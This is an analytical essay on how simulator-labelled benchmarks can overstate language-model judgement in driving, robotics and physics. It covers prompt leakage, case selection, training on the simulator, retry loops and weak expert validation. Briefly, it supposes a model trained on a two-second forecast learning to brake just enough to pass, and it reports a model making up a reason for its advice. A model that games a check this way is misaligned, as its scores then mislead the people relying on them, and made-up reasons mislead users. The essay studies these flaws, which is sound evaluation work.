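The physics of balance is the same in both versions and easy for an engine to compute, so faulty labels probably do not explain these gaps. Mak and colleagues suggest that the closed models, such as GPT-5, learned from web images that look more like a real tabletop than a stylised drawing. If so, the simulated score understates how well GPT-5 judges real objects, even if every label is correct.

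The models also rank differently on the simulated videos than on the real ones. GPT-5 comes first on the real videos and fifth on the simulated ones, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.02. Another table in the paper lists DeepSeek-R1 at 48% on the real videos, and using that score would raise the correlation to about 0.15. Either way, the simulated scores would have been almost useless for choosing the best of these models for real scenes.

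The samples are small, however. The percentages are consistent with 40 questions of each kind, which gives each score a standard error of up to 8 percentage points. GPT-5's drop of 35 points is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but gaps of 2.5 points could easily be, so several neighbours in the ranking could change places. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle drawings better. Mak and colleagues leave friction, collisions and fluids for future work, so the comparison doesn't cover the situations where an engine's approximations matter most.

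### Similar success, different behaviour

X2Real compares simulation and reality for robot policies, the models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. X Square Robot recreated eight real tabletop tasks in simulation, matching the lighting, objects and robot by hand. The developers replayed recorded commands from the real robot and tuned the simulated controller until the simulated arms followed nearly the same paths as the real ones. They then tested one policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, in both settings, having trained it for these tasks only on real demonstrations.

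For the five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96. With three harder tasks that require precision, it fell to 0.74. The correlation of 0.84 in the report's abstract covers all eight tasks but uses a progress score that gives partial credit.

Correlations from so few tasks are very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.51 to 1.00 for the five tasks and 0.07 to 0.95 for all eight. The data points are different tasks for the same policy, so the correlation suggests that the simulator can predict which tasks are hard for this policy, but not that it can predict which of two policies is better.

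A correlation can also be high when the real and simulated success rates on an individual task are far apart. In one of the precision tasks, the robot has to put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf. It succeeded in 70% of the real trials and none of the simulated ones. When a simulated attempt failed, the legs of the glasses sometimes folded, and the policy could not continue.

Similar success rates can also hide differences in how the robot behaves. The robot put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of the real trials and 80% of the simulated ones. But the real robot picked up the spoon at the first attempt, while the simulated one made repeated attempts in nearly every run and needed ten in the example that X Square Robot analysed. The simulator is therefore usually right about whether the robot will get the spoon into the bowl, but usually wrong about whether it will pick up the spoon at the first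 attempt.

X Square Robot isn't sure whether the simulator, the controller or the rendering is responsible. It points out that matching an arm's path may not be enough for tasks that involve contact, which also depend on how objects give way and on unmeasured forces. A few real trials can correct a simulated success rate, as in a method called SureSim, but they would not reveal the repeated attempts unless somebody counted them.

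### Adequate for which question?

An omission that barely affects a simulator's answer to one question can make its answer to another wrong. Suppose 1 driver in 1,000 reacts after 2.5 seconds and all the others react after 1 second. The average reaction time is 1.0015 seconds, so a simulator that gives every driver a 1-second reaction will get travel times almost exactly right. Travel times depend on the traffic lights, the number of cars and what most drivers do. But if only the slow-reacting drivers run into the car ahead, the same simulator will miss every rear-end crash. The traffic simulator VISSIM showed this pattern on an arterial road in Sungnam, South Korea, where it reproduced speeds and flows well but was not detailed enough to analyse safety.

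Improving a simulator for one purpose can make it worse for another. FHWA found that some rules that eliminated simulated crashes also reduced the number of cars that could get through a junction. A researcher who validates travel times and then adds such rules to make conflicts more believable has to check the travel times again.

The evidence that supports a label therefore depends on what the question asks:

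| Question | What the answer depends on | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How long will this queue take to clear? | Traffic lights, number of cars, typical drivers | Measured flows and travel times |
| Will these two cars reach the junction within 3 seconds of each other? | Speeds, distances, whether anyone slows down | Recorded trajectories |
| Is this junction unusually dangerous? | Rare errors, pedestrians, layout | Crash records from junctions with similar traffic |
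| How far will this block slide? | Friction | Measured slides on the same surface |
| Will the robot succeed at the first attempt? | Grip and contact | Real trials with every attempt counted |

When the evidence for a question is missing, a researcher can sometimes change the question to fit the simulator. The program in Masri and colleagues' junction study assumes that every driver holds a constant speed, so its labels for whether two real cars are in danger are doubtful. But it can correctly compute which car would arrive first if neither driver slowed down. A test built on that second question would have sound labels, although it would measure arithmetic more than judgement about traffic.

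## How an evaluation comes to look more accurate than it is

Shared errors inflate a score only where the simulator is wrong. Even when every label is correct, a model without good judgement can score well if the prompt contains the label in another form, the test omits cases the model would get wrong, or the model was trained on the same simulator. Using one simulator to select the cases, supply warnings for the prompt and mark the answers creates a further problem.

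### When the prompt contains the answer

Leakage occurs when the prompt or the training data contains the quantity or rule that determines the label. Gao, Piccinini and Betz (2025), in *Risk-Aware Driving Scenario Analysis with Large Language Models*, provide a clear example because they asked the same question with three amounts of help. They ran driving scenarios in CommonRoad, a simulation framework for testing programs that plan a car's path, and used 100 in which the test car hit an obstacle, such as another vehicle. They then asked GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to name the obstacle.

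| What the prompt contained for each obstacle | Correct obstacle named |
|---|---|
| Map coordinates, heading, speed, acceleration and lane | under 25% |
| Position and speed relative to the test car, with its direction and motion in words | about 75% |
| Distance and time to collision, with thresholds for scoring risk | over 90% |

When the prompt gives map coordinates, the model has to work out how far each obstacle is from the test car at each moment, allowing for the size and heading of both. A scene with 10 obstacles and 50 moments requires 500 such comparisons. For the second prompt, a program has already converted the coordinates into distances ahead and to the side, and added a phrase about each obstacle's motion, such as driving towards the car from the front.

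The third prompt lists the remaining distance and the time to collision in each direction, and explains how to turn these numbers into a risk score, where 0 means a collision. The model only has to find the obstacle whose distances have fallen to zero, give it a score of 0 and copy out its number, none of which requires recognising that the figures describe cars.

Gao and colleagues point out that the model still has to apply the thresholds and combine the scores. That takes some skill in reading a long table and following instructions, but the program has already done the geometric calculations. Their description of the result as close to a human expert's analysis is misleading because a spreadsheet could produce the same answers from the same inputs.

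There is a good practical argument for supplying these values. A self-driving car already measures distances and speeds, and a program on its computer can easily calculate the time to collision. If engineers plan to combine that program with a language model, they should test the two together. But the score then measures their combined performance, and the engineers still need to know how much the language model adds to what the program could do alone.

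*From Words to Collisions* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025), an expanded and retitled version of the team's earlier study, does not compare the models with traditional metrics such as time to collision, because those metrics generated the ground truth. The comparison would be unfair, since a short program that applied the same metrics would presumably score 100%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 88% with its best prompt. But reporting both figures would show that the test measures how closely a language model can imitate a calculation.

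A second check is to remove the supplied values from the prompt. *SACA* (2025) does this with a fine-tuned language model that chooses how a car should avoid a collision. In one version, the researchers removed the risk assessment and the predicted intentions of other road users, leaving only raw motion data. In scenes with no risk of collision, the penalty was 0.5 points for an unnecessary moderate manoeuvre and 1 point for an extreme one. Without the risk information, the model's average penalty was 0.39, the highest of the methods compared. It must therefore have made unnecessary manoeuvres in at least 39% of these scenes, if all the manoeuvres were extreme, and at most 78%, if all were moderate.

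Researchers can also end the prompt before the event. In another test, Gao and colleagues gave the model one second of history for vehicles within 30 metres and asked whether the scene would become safety-critical. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right in 166 of 200 cases, or 83%, without being given the outcome. It may still have relied on the label rule, because the prompt included the same time-to-collision and distance thresholds that generate the risk labels.

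The same test suggests that the low scores with map coordinates partly reflect the amount of text. Gemini 1.5 Pro identified 45 of 100 safety-critical scenes from the coordinates of one second of nearby traffic, but only 12 of 100 collisions from those of full scenarios. The comparison is rough because the questions were different. But a model that does poorly with thousands of coordinates may still have some ability to judge what makes a scene dangerous, so the lowest score in the original study, like the highest, is not a clean measure of judgement.

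Planting a contradiction in a prompt can show which information a model uses. Suppose a prompt contains both the positions of the vehicles and the time to collision. The researcher changes the time for one obstacle from 0.4 to 9 seconds and leaves the positions unchanged. If the model now calls the obstacle harmless, it was relying on the supplied time. That can be reasonable, since a driver would also trust a working instrument, but the original score then mostly measured how well the model reads the supplied time.

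### Which cases count

The first version of the study contained no safe scenarios, so a model that predicted a collision every time would not be penalized for false alarms. Leaving out safe scenarios made sense for testing whether a model could identify which obstacle hits the car, because that question has no answer in a safe scenario. But the results can't support the broader claim that language models can tell whether a scenario is safety-critical.

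The revised study added 100 safe runs to 100 collisions. These are Gemini 1.5 Pro's results with prompts that describe obstacles relative to the test car:

| Prompt | Collisions found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 54 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 77% |
| With more context | 66 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 79% |
| With more context and step-by-step reasoning | 75 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 83.5% |
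| With more context, step-by-step reasoning and examples | 96 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 88% |

Better prompts raised the model's score by 42 points on the collision cases, but by 11 points across all 200 cases. The model became better at telling collisions from safe runs, but it also became more inclined to answer "collision", and both changes would have looked like progress on a test without safe runs.

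Testing a model on equal numbers of collisions and safe runs is a sensible way to measure how often it misses a collision and how often it raises a false alarm. If researchers sampled ordinary driving, they might need millions of scenes to find 100 collisions. But the precision from a balanced test is misleading if a reader applies it to a setting where collisions are rarer. In the balanced test, 96 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 116 alarms were correct, a precision of 83%.

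Gao and colleagues drew their 200 cases from about 1,000 collisions and 4,700 safe runs. On all of those runs, with the same simulator and error rates, the same model would flag 960 of the collisions and raise 940 false alarms on the safe runs, so only about half of its alarms would be correct. If 1 run in 1,000 ended in a collision, about 1 alarm in 200 would be correct.

Selection can also happen after the model has answered. The first version of the study left some mismatched answers out of its accuracy count. Suppose a model names the right obstacle in 80 of 100 cases and the wrong one in 10, and the researchers exclude the other 10. Its accuracy is 80% over all 100 cases but 89% over the remaining 90. Excluding an answer can be reasonable if, for example, a faulty program garbled it. But if the model failed to give a usable answer, a user would face the same failure.

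A simple safeguard is to publish the counts behind each accuracy figure, so that readers can check that they add up to the number of cases. In the revised study, the counts for Gemini 1.5 Pro add up to 200, but those for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each add up to 204, with 104 safe runs instead of 100. The four extra cases hardly matter here, because the three models' accuracies are all between 88% and 89%, too close to rank anyway. But readers could not have found the discrepancy or judged its effect from percentages alone.

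When some methods raise alarms more readily than others, researchers can compare them at the same false-alarm rate, so that no method scores better just by raising more alarms. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adjusts each method's threshold until all of them raise false alarms equally often, then counts the collisions each one detects. To include a language model that answers only "yes" or "no", researchers need to ask it for a risk score instead.

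### Training on the simulator

A model trained on a simulator's labels will usually agree with that simulator more often. The junction study does not show how much of its fine-tuning gain came from better judgement. Sim2Reason offers more evidence, because Prabhudesai and colleagues also tested their models on questions that MuJoCo had not labelled.

The training was mainly reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts that match the simulator's label more likely. This directly trains the model to agree with the simulator, which is also what the simulated test measures.

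In the table, "RL" stands for reinforcement learning. "SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions.

| Model and training | Simulated questions | Olympiad mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, RL | 4.8% → 12.5% | 5.7% → 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 7.7% → 16.3% | 10.7% → 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RL | 7.0% → 17.0% | 16.1% → 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RL | 8.9% → 21.9% | 19.8% → 25.2% |
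| Qwen3-30B, RL | 14.8% → 17.4% | 35.6% → 40.0% |
| 32B model, RL (second comparison) | 14.0% → 32.0% | 19.8% → 25.2% |
| 32B model, SFT (second comparison) | 14.0% → 16.0% | 19.8% → 15.9% |

The paper reports two simulated baselines for the 32B model, 8.9% and 14.0%, although the model's olympiad scores are the same in both comparisons. The baselines probably come from different sets of simulated questions. Reinforcement learning added 13 points on one set and 18 on the other, so the size of a simulated gain depends heavily on which questions the program generates.

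Reinforcement learning improved all five models on the olympiad problems, which is evidence that they learned something useful beyond the simulator. But a model's gain on simulated questions is a poor guide to its gain on the olympiad. Qwen2.5-14B gained 10.0 points on simulated questions and Qwen3-30B gained 2.6, yet both gained 4.4 on the olympiad. Qwen3-30B had half as many training steps, which may explain its smaller gain on simulated questions but makes its equal gain on the olympiad more surprising.

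After supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 question-answer pairs, with solutions by stronger models, the 32B model's simulated score rose by 2.0 points but its olympiad score fell by 3.9. A researcher with only the simulated test would have concluded that the training worked. Prabhudesai and colleagues suspect that the training changed the model too much and made it forget some of its general reasoning ability. The fall amounts to only three of 77 problems, so it could be partly chance, but there is no sign that the simulated gain carried over to the olympiad problems.

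It can still be reasonable to train on a simulator. The purpose is to produce a better model, and the other tests give some grounds for optimism. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-32B improved from 34.4% to 52.3% on mechanics problems from an Indian entrance examination, and by 3 to 4 points on two other collections of physics problems. Learning MuJoCo's quirks can't alone explain these gains, because MuJoCo did not supply the answers to those problems.

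The model may still have learned something other than physics. The same training raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 78.4% to 82.8%. In a separate experiment, training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems alone raised its olympiad score from 5.7% to 10.0%, more than half the gain it made with simulated physics. Practice at long calculations probably explains much of the improvement. In the same paper, Qwen3-30B became more accurate as its answers grew longer during training, which would fit this explanation.

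The most useful check is therefore to test the model, before and after training, on questions with labels from another source, as Prabhudesai and colleagues did. Where no such questions exist, a second physics engine can help. Prabhudesai and colleagues had language models convert some of Sim2Reason's building blocks from MuJoCo to NVIDIA Omniverse, another simulation platform, and the conversion worked for every block that Omniverse's physics engine supports. A gain that disappears in the second engine would point to something specific to MuJoCo. The researcher should also rewrite the English templates, because a gain that remains could still come from familiar wording.

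### One simulator in several roles

K-Risk, released in July 2026, is a collection of 31,398 high-risk driving events from 20 sets of recorded traffic in Europe, China and the United States. In *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) also used it to test a language model's decisions. For each of 262 extreme events, the model read a description of the scene and chose one of five actions: carry on, change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right, accelerate or decelerate. A simulator checked the action. If it led to a collision, the model received a message about what went wrong and tried again.

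The simulator found 12 collisions in the first trial (4.58%), 7 in the second (2.67%) and 5 in the third (1.91%). The paper counts 14 (5.34%) for the human drivers in the same events. It looks as though the model started out slightly safer than people and then learned to be much safer.

The word "simulator" may suggest a program like SUMO, whose drivers respond to one another. In K-Risk, it refers to a two-second forecast in which the vehicles hold their acceleration and steering constant. The same forecast, or the flags it produces, appears at almost every step:

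| Step | What decides the result | How the drivers behave |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting extreme events | Time to collision below 2 seconds, or an overlap in the forecast | Recorded driving, extended without reactions |
| Writing warnings for the prompt | Flags for short times to collision, forecast overlaps and abrupt manoeuvres | Recorded driving, extended without reactions |
| Counting human collisions | The recording | Real people |
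| Counting the model's collisions | An overlap in the forecast | The test car takes the chosen action; nobody reacts |
| Asking the model to try again | An overlap in the forecast | The test car takes the chosen action; nobody reacts |

#### What a two-second forecast misses

One of the paper's examples shows how much the forecast's length matters. A car is travelling at 7.08 m/s, and the car in front has almost stopped. Their centres are 14.5 metres apart, so if both are 4.5 metres long, the gap between them is about 10 metres. The model correctly chooses to decelerate, but the list of actions doesn't specify how hard.

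If the car brakes at 2.3 m/s², it covers 9.6 metres in two seconds. The forecast ends there, with a gap of about 40 centimetres and no collision. But the car is still moving at 2.5 m/s, and it hits the car in front about 0.2 seconds later. It has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more to stop in time, but 2.1 m/s² is enough to pass the test.

The car in front also shows that a constant-acceleration forecast needs care. It is moving at 0.03 m/s and braking at 5.17 m/s², so constant acceleration would send it about 10 metres backwards within two seconds. A sensible program stops a braking car when its speed reaches zero, but that rule can affect the label too.

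The forecast can also predict collisions that real drivers would avoid. Suppose the test car brakes from 10 m/s at 6 m/s², with another car 11 metres behind at the same speed. If the second driver never reacts, the cars overlap within two seconds. A driver who reacts after 1 second and brakes equally hard stops with a metre to spare. The errors go in both directions, so there is no simple way to tell whether the reported collision rates are too low or too high.

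#### Why the collisions fall

The comparison with human drivers mixes two measurements. The 14 human collisions come from recordings of what happened, and the model's 12 come from the forecast. For a fair comparison, Huang and colleagues would have to run the drivers' actions through the forecast too. Even then, a difference of two collisions in 262 events could easily be due to chance.

Repeated attempts are a simpler explanation than learning for the fall from 12 collisions to 5. If the model retries only failed events and successful ones keep their result, the number of collisions can never rise. Suppose each new attempt has a 40% chance of passing. Then 12 failures would fall to about 7 after one retry and 4 after two, close to the reported 7 and 5. A program that picked another action at random could produce the same pattern if enough of the remaining actions passed.

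Leakage and selection also affect the result. In the example with the stopped car, the prompt includes an estimated time to collision of 1.6 seconds and an instruction to decelerate immediately, so choosing "decelerate" takes little independent judgement. Since all 262 events are dangerous, the test can't measure how often the model would brake unnecessarily. A program that always decelerated might do well, and its collision count would be a useful baseline.

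Huang and colleagues can reasonably use their method to build a dataset. Rejecting actions that fail even a basic check should remove some bad examples, and the number of attempts the model needed doesn't matter for that purpose. A self-driving car could also run the same two-second forecast before acting, which would make the retries part of the system. But every action then has to pass the forecast, so a separate test is needed to show whether the actions are safe. The paper suggests NeuroNCAP, an external benchmark, for testing closed-loop driving, where the scene responds to the car's actions.

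Separate tests will matter even more if developers adopt the paper's training proposals. It suggests using the simulator's result as a reward in reinforcement learning and treating third attempts as better answers than first attempts. A model trained this way would probably score well on the forecast used to train it. It might learn to brake just hard enough to avoid an overlap for two seconds.

Using a simulator in a loop is less of a problem when the aim is to find cases where a system fails in that simulator. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking to Collide*, have language models write code that makes a nearby vehicle endanger a self-driving car. A further step revises the code until the simulated encounter reaches a chosen level of risk. They report a collision rate of 75%, which is good evidence that the search works but doesn't show how often the car would crash in traffic, because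 few drivers deliberately endanger other cars.

#### Testing the test

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) tested a common type of collision checker, which divides the road into a grid, on recordings from a car that had not hit anything. With squares 0.6 metres wide, the checker reported collisions in 3.0% of the validation samples and 4.8% of the training samples. In one example, reducing the squares from 0.5 to 0.1 metres removed the false collision.

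K-Risk's forecast works differently and may have a much lower false-collision rate. But all three of the model's reported collision rates are below 4.8%, so even a small false-collision rate would matter. Running recorded near misses through the forecast would measure that rate.

This test finds false collisions but not missed ones. To find missed collisions, researchers need labels from a source that had no part in selecting the events or writing the prompt. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) takes a similar precaution when it evaluates measures of driving safety. Only one of its two datasets, DeepAccident, comes with its own collision labels. The researchers label the other with a geometric overlap test and base their claims about agreement with collisions only on DeepAccident.

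For each problem, the table below lists a sign that readers can look for in a published study and a check that researchers can run.

| Mechanism | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The prompt contains the quantity or threshold behind the label | Score a short program with the same inputs, then remove the values and test the model again |
| Selection | Every case is dangerous, or the counts do not add up to the number of cases | Add safe cases and report misses, false alarms and excluded answers |
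| Training on the simulator | The training and test labels come from the same program | Compare scores before and after training on questions labelled by another source |
| One simulator in several roles | The program that marks the answers also selects events, writes warnings or triggers retries | Score first attempts with a separate simulator, and run drives with known outcomes through the original one |

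## What expert validation can and cannot establish

Researchers who want a check from outside the simulator often turn to experts in the field. "Validated by experts" can describe several different checks, and passing one is weak evidence of passing the others.

### Four separate checks

A scene from the junction study by Masri and colleagues shows how the checks differ. Car V5284 approaches from the north at 59.44 km/h, is 248.61 metres from the junction and will turn left. Car V6460 approaches from the south at 73.17 km/h, is 363.19 metres away and will go straight.

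An expert could first check whether the scenario is realistic. Both approach speeds are plausible, but a real driver would slow down well before the turn rather than turn left at 59 km/h. On a curve with a radius of 15 metres, that speed would require a sideways acceleration of about 18 m/s², nearly twice gravity and more than ordinary tyres can provide.

Checking the label rule is a different task. At constant speed, V5284 arrives after 15.1 seconds and V6460 after 17.9. An expert might accept that cars on crossing paths conflict if they arrive close together, but still object to assuming constant speeds or ask whether a gap of 2.8 seconds counts as close.

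The expert could also check an individual label. Most engineers would probably call this scene a conflict, because V5284 turns across the path of an oncoming car. Even if a rule is sensible, the program may apply it wrongly and produce an incorrect label. In the earlier four-car example, the program makes a car going straight yield to a turning car, contrary to the study's own priority rules.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini correctly answered that V5284 and V6460 conflict, but then told V6460 to yield so that "the smaller vehicle" could go first. That instruction was wrong, because under the study's rules the car going straight has priority over the one turning left. The prompt also contains no vehicle sizes, so the model had made up the reason. In another scene, the model described a car as "already entering the intersection" when it was 207.91 metres, or about 10 seconds, away.

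| If an expert approves | This can still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The scenario | The cut-off for a conflict |
| The label rule | A label that the program computed incorrectly |
| The label | The model's advice or its reasons |
| The model's output | The label, because advice such as "slow down" is acceptable in almost any scene |

### The claim in the junction study

Masri and colleagues write that their truth values "were validated by traffic engineering experts". They say this when discussing the model's written reports, where the truth values cover conflicts, yielding decisions, priorities and waiting times. The conclusion adds only that the model achieved its scores "with the help of traffic experts".

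The paper does not report how many experts took part, how many scenes they checked, whether they saw the program's labels before giving their own answers, or whether they corrected anything. It also gives no measure of agreement. It is unclear whether the experts checked the yes-or-no labels behind the 83% score. They may have been among the authors, one of whom works at a road-safety research centre.

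Each test set has 2,000 scenes. Checking them at a minute each would take one person more than 33 hours, so the experts probably checked only a sample, or only the rule. Engineers who checked the four-car example pair by pair would probably have objected to the conflicts between cars whose paths seem never to meet, but engineers who heard only a description of the rule would have had no reason to object.

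A claim of expert validation is some evidence that people with relevant training found the approach reasonable. It can't support any figure for the share of labels that are correct.

### An expert and a model judge

Other studies report their expert checks in more detail. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller in a transcribed flight over San Francisco Bay. GPT-5.5 rated the models' transmissions from 1 to 5, and a human expert then rated 180 of the same transmissions. The expert checked outputs rather than simulator labels, but the same methods would work for labels.

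The two sets of overall ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 and a weighted kappa of 0.60. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two engineers each call 10 of 100 scenes a conflict, and 5 of those scenes are the same. They agree on these 5 and on 85 of the others, or 90%. If each had picked 10 scenes at random, they would agree on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had called 50 scenes a conflict, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

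For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Ghazanfari and colleagues used the version in which the penalty is the square of the difference, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Kappa also falls when one rater is more generous than the other, which does not affect a Spearman correlation. The expert's overall ratings were 0.79 points higher on average. Subtracting 0.79 from each rating would leave the Spearman correlation unchanged but raise weighted kappa to about 0.7.

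The average difference depends on which outputs the expert saw. The expert rated outputs 0.40 points higher than GPT-5.5 did when GPT-5.5 had given them a 4 or 5, but 1.44 points higher when it had given them a 1 or 2. GPT-5.5's average rating was 3.12 in the sample and about 2.3 across all 4,500 outputs it rated, so the sample was better than the full set, although the paper describes it as weighted towards poor outputs. The average difference across the full set was therefore probably larger than 0.79.

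Neither statistic shows which rater is right, and the expert can be wrong. In one exchange, a model told the pilot about traffic approaching "runway 31 left". GPT-5.5 gave the transmission an overall rating of 1, partly for inventing this traffic. The expert gave it 5 on every criterion, including the one for not inventing information. The printed part of the conversation doesn't mention this traffic, so GPT-5.5 seems to have been right on that point.

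### Anchoring

The expert entered ratings on a form that already showed GPT-5.5's scores. This invites anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring probably inflated the agreement, but nobody can tell by how much without blind ratings for comparison.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how large the effect can be. In its experiment, 410 online workers marked themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, in excerpts from community conversations. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw suggestions from a language model, while others worked unaided.

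The researchers then used the workers' labels to score GPT-4, one of the models that had made the suggestions. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided. The same answers scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect. The suggestions did not seem to make workers careless, since they failed about as many comprehension checks with suggestions as without. Workers also generally reported more confidence in their answers when they had suggestions, so an annotator's confidence is poor evidence that they were not anchored.

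Schroeder and colleagues studied online workers labelling subjective themes, and they note that domain experts may be less susceptible to GPT-4's suggestions. Some of the change in the workers' labels may also have been an improvement, if GPT-4 pointed out themes they had missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) found such cases in a study of what texts reveal about their speakers. Annotators in that study gave their own answers before seeing the model's, so researchers can examine each change and decide whether it corrected a mistake.

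### Comparing experts with each other

A single expert's ratings can't show how much experts differ. *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (Selak, Krechel and colleagues, 2026) used two experts to check an AI agent that answers questions about simulated production lines, such as which process is the bottleneck. The experts scored 30 answers without seeing each other's ratings or the model judges' ratings.

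On a scale from 0 to 100, the two experts' ratings differed by 10.67 points on average and had a Pearson correlation of 0.81. With only 30 cases, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.63 to 0.90. The best model judge, GPT-4.1, differed from the average of the experts' ratings by 7.33 points. Selak and colleagues point out that this does not make it better than an expert, because averaging two ratings removes some of the random variation.

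The experts saw a reference answer for each question. Some reference answers in the dataset came from the agent itself, and an expert approved them afterwards. Two experts could therefore agree that a response matches the reference while both overlook an error in the reference. The questions are also about the simulation, so an answer can be correct even if the simulated production line is a poor match for a real one.

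*Bench4Merge* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used more experts. It uses the language model DeepSeek-R1 to score cars from 0 to 10 on how well they merge into dense simulated traffic. Ten experts worked in five pairs, and each pair scored the same 20 runs. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Runs | Between the two experts | Model and first expert | Model and second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
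| Set 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Set 2 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Set 3 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Set 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Set 5 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In three of the five sets, the model agreed with each expert more closely than the experts agreed with each other. This could mean that DeepSeek-R1 judges merging about as well as an expert, but the data format and the prompt may also have contributed to the agreement. The experts received the data in the same format as the model, along with video, and the model's prompt includes thresholds for a good merge. In the published example, the prompt states that a distance under 6 metres from another vehicle can be considered dangerous, and gives limits for comfortable changes in acceleration and an efficient merging time.

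If the experts saw these thresholds too, the high correlations partly show that people and models can apply the same rules, but they don't show that 6 metres is the right limit. To test that, Wang and colleagues would need ratings from experts who watched the videos without seeing any thresholds.

In the third set, the model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the experts' average but typically differed from it by about 1.8 points on the ten-point scale.

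### A sound design

A researcher could check the labels in the junction study as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of scenes from the test set. Add a separate batch of scenes in which the model and the simulator disagree.
2. Give at least two experts the same description that the model reads, without the label or the model's answer. Have them answer separately, and allow "can't tell" as an answer.
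3. Ask each expert how close two arrivals must be to count as a conflict, before revealing the program's cut-off.
4. Reveal the label and let the experts revise their answers, keeping a record of the originals.
5. Publish every expert's answers, including the cases on which they disagreed.

Letting experts answer "can't tell" identifies descriptions that leave out something the label depends on, such as where the exits are. Asking them where they would put the cut-off tests the label rule separately from the labels. If their cut-offs range from 1 to 4 seconds, labels for crossing cars that arrive between 1 and 4 seconds apart are a matter of convention.

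If the experts also judge the written advice, the researcher can mix the model's reports with the program's and hide the source of each. The experts should rate the instruction and the explanation separately, since the model can get one right and the other wrong.

If a dataset records only the experts' consensus, it can't be used to calculate how well they agreed. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that reads head scans for signs of stroke, had two readers but recorded only their consensus. The researchers therefore had to test how their results would change under assumed error rates.

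### Why checking only the disagreements fails

If experts check only the cases in which the model and the simulator disagree, they will miss errors that the two share. Limiting the checks this way can be appealing because experts' time is expensive.

Suppose a model and a simulator agree on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Experts check only the other 100 and find that the simulator is right in 70 and the model in 30. Crediting the model for those 30 raises its score from 90% to 93%. But if 90 of the 900 agreements are shared errors, the model's true accuracy is 84%.

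When experts review only the cases where the model and simulator disagree, the model's score can only rise, because some mismatches become matches and never the reverse. The review shows that the simulator is right more often than the model, here by 4 percentage points. It can't show whether their accuracies are 97% and 93% or 88% and 84%. Checking a random sample of 100 agreements would distinguish these cases much better, since it would contain about 10 shared errors if the lower figures are correct.

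Medical researchers call the practice of resolving only the disagreements "discrepant resolution". The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's sensitivity and specificity from it, even when a reference standard is used to resolve the disagreements. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also reports that it is usually not recommended because it produces biased estimates.

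Checking the disagreements is still a quick way to find faults in the simulator, but the researcher has to keep them separate from the random sample when estimating how many labels are wrong.

### How many labels to check

Suppose experts check 100 randomly chosen labels and find no errors. If 3% of all the labels were wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the error rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a sample with no errors is 3 divided by the number of labels checked.

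| Labels checked, with no errors found | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

In a test set of 2,000 scenes, a 3% error rate means 60 wrong labels. A model that agrees with 83% of the labels could then have a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 86%, by the bound derived earlier. That range is narrow enough for many purposes, but too wide for ranking models that are a point or two apart.

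The limit is much weaker for rare events. If 5% of the scenes are dangerous, a random sample of 100 contains about five dangerous ones. Finding no errors in those five still allows an error rate of up to 45% on dangerous scenes. Checking more scenes labelled "dangerous" would not reveal the dangers the simulator missed, because those scenes are labelled "safe". The researcher has to check many more of the scenes labelled "safe" to find them.

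This arithmetic also assumes that the experts are always right. If an expert is wrong in 5% of cases, about five of every 100 correct yes-or-no labels will appear wrong. A second expert helps identify the first expert's mistakes, unless both make the same ones. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* found that when a medical test and its reference both depend on unreliable expert readings, the test's measured accuracy is too low. It recommends having several experts read the same cases so researchers can measure kappa and correct for the unreliability.

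### Where experts are weak

A second program can check arithmetic, such as arrival times, more reliably than experts can. Few people can see at a glance that a car 94.67 metres away and travelling at 47.69 km/h will arrive in 7.1 seconds. People also find it hard to judge speed from film, especially when a car is coming towards the camera. If a program checks the arrival times, experts can concentrate on whether a given gap is dangerous.

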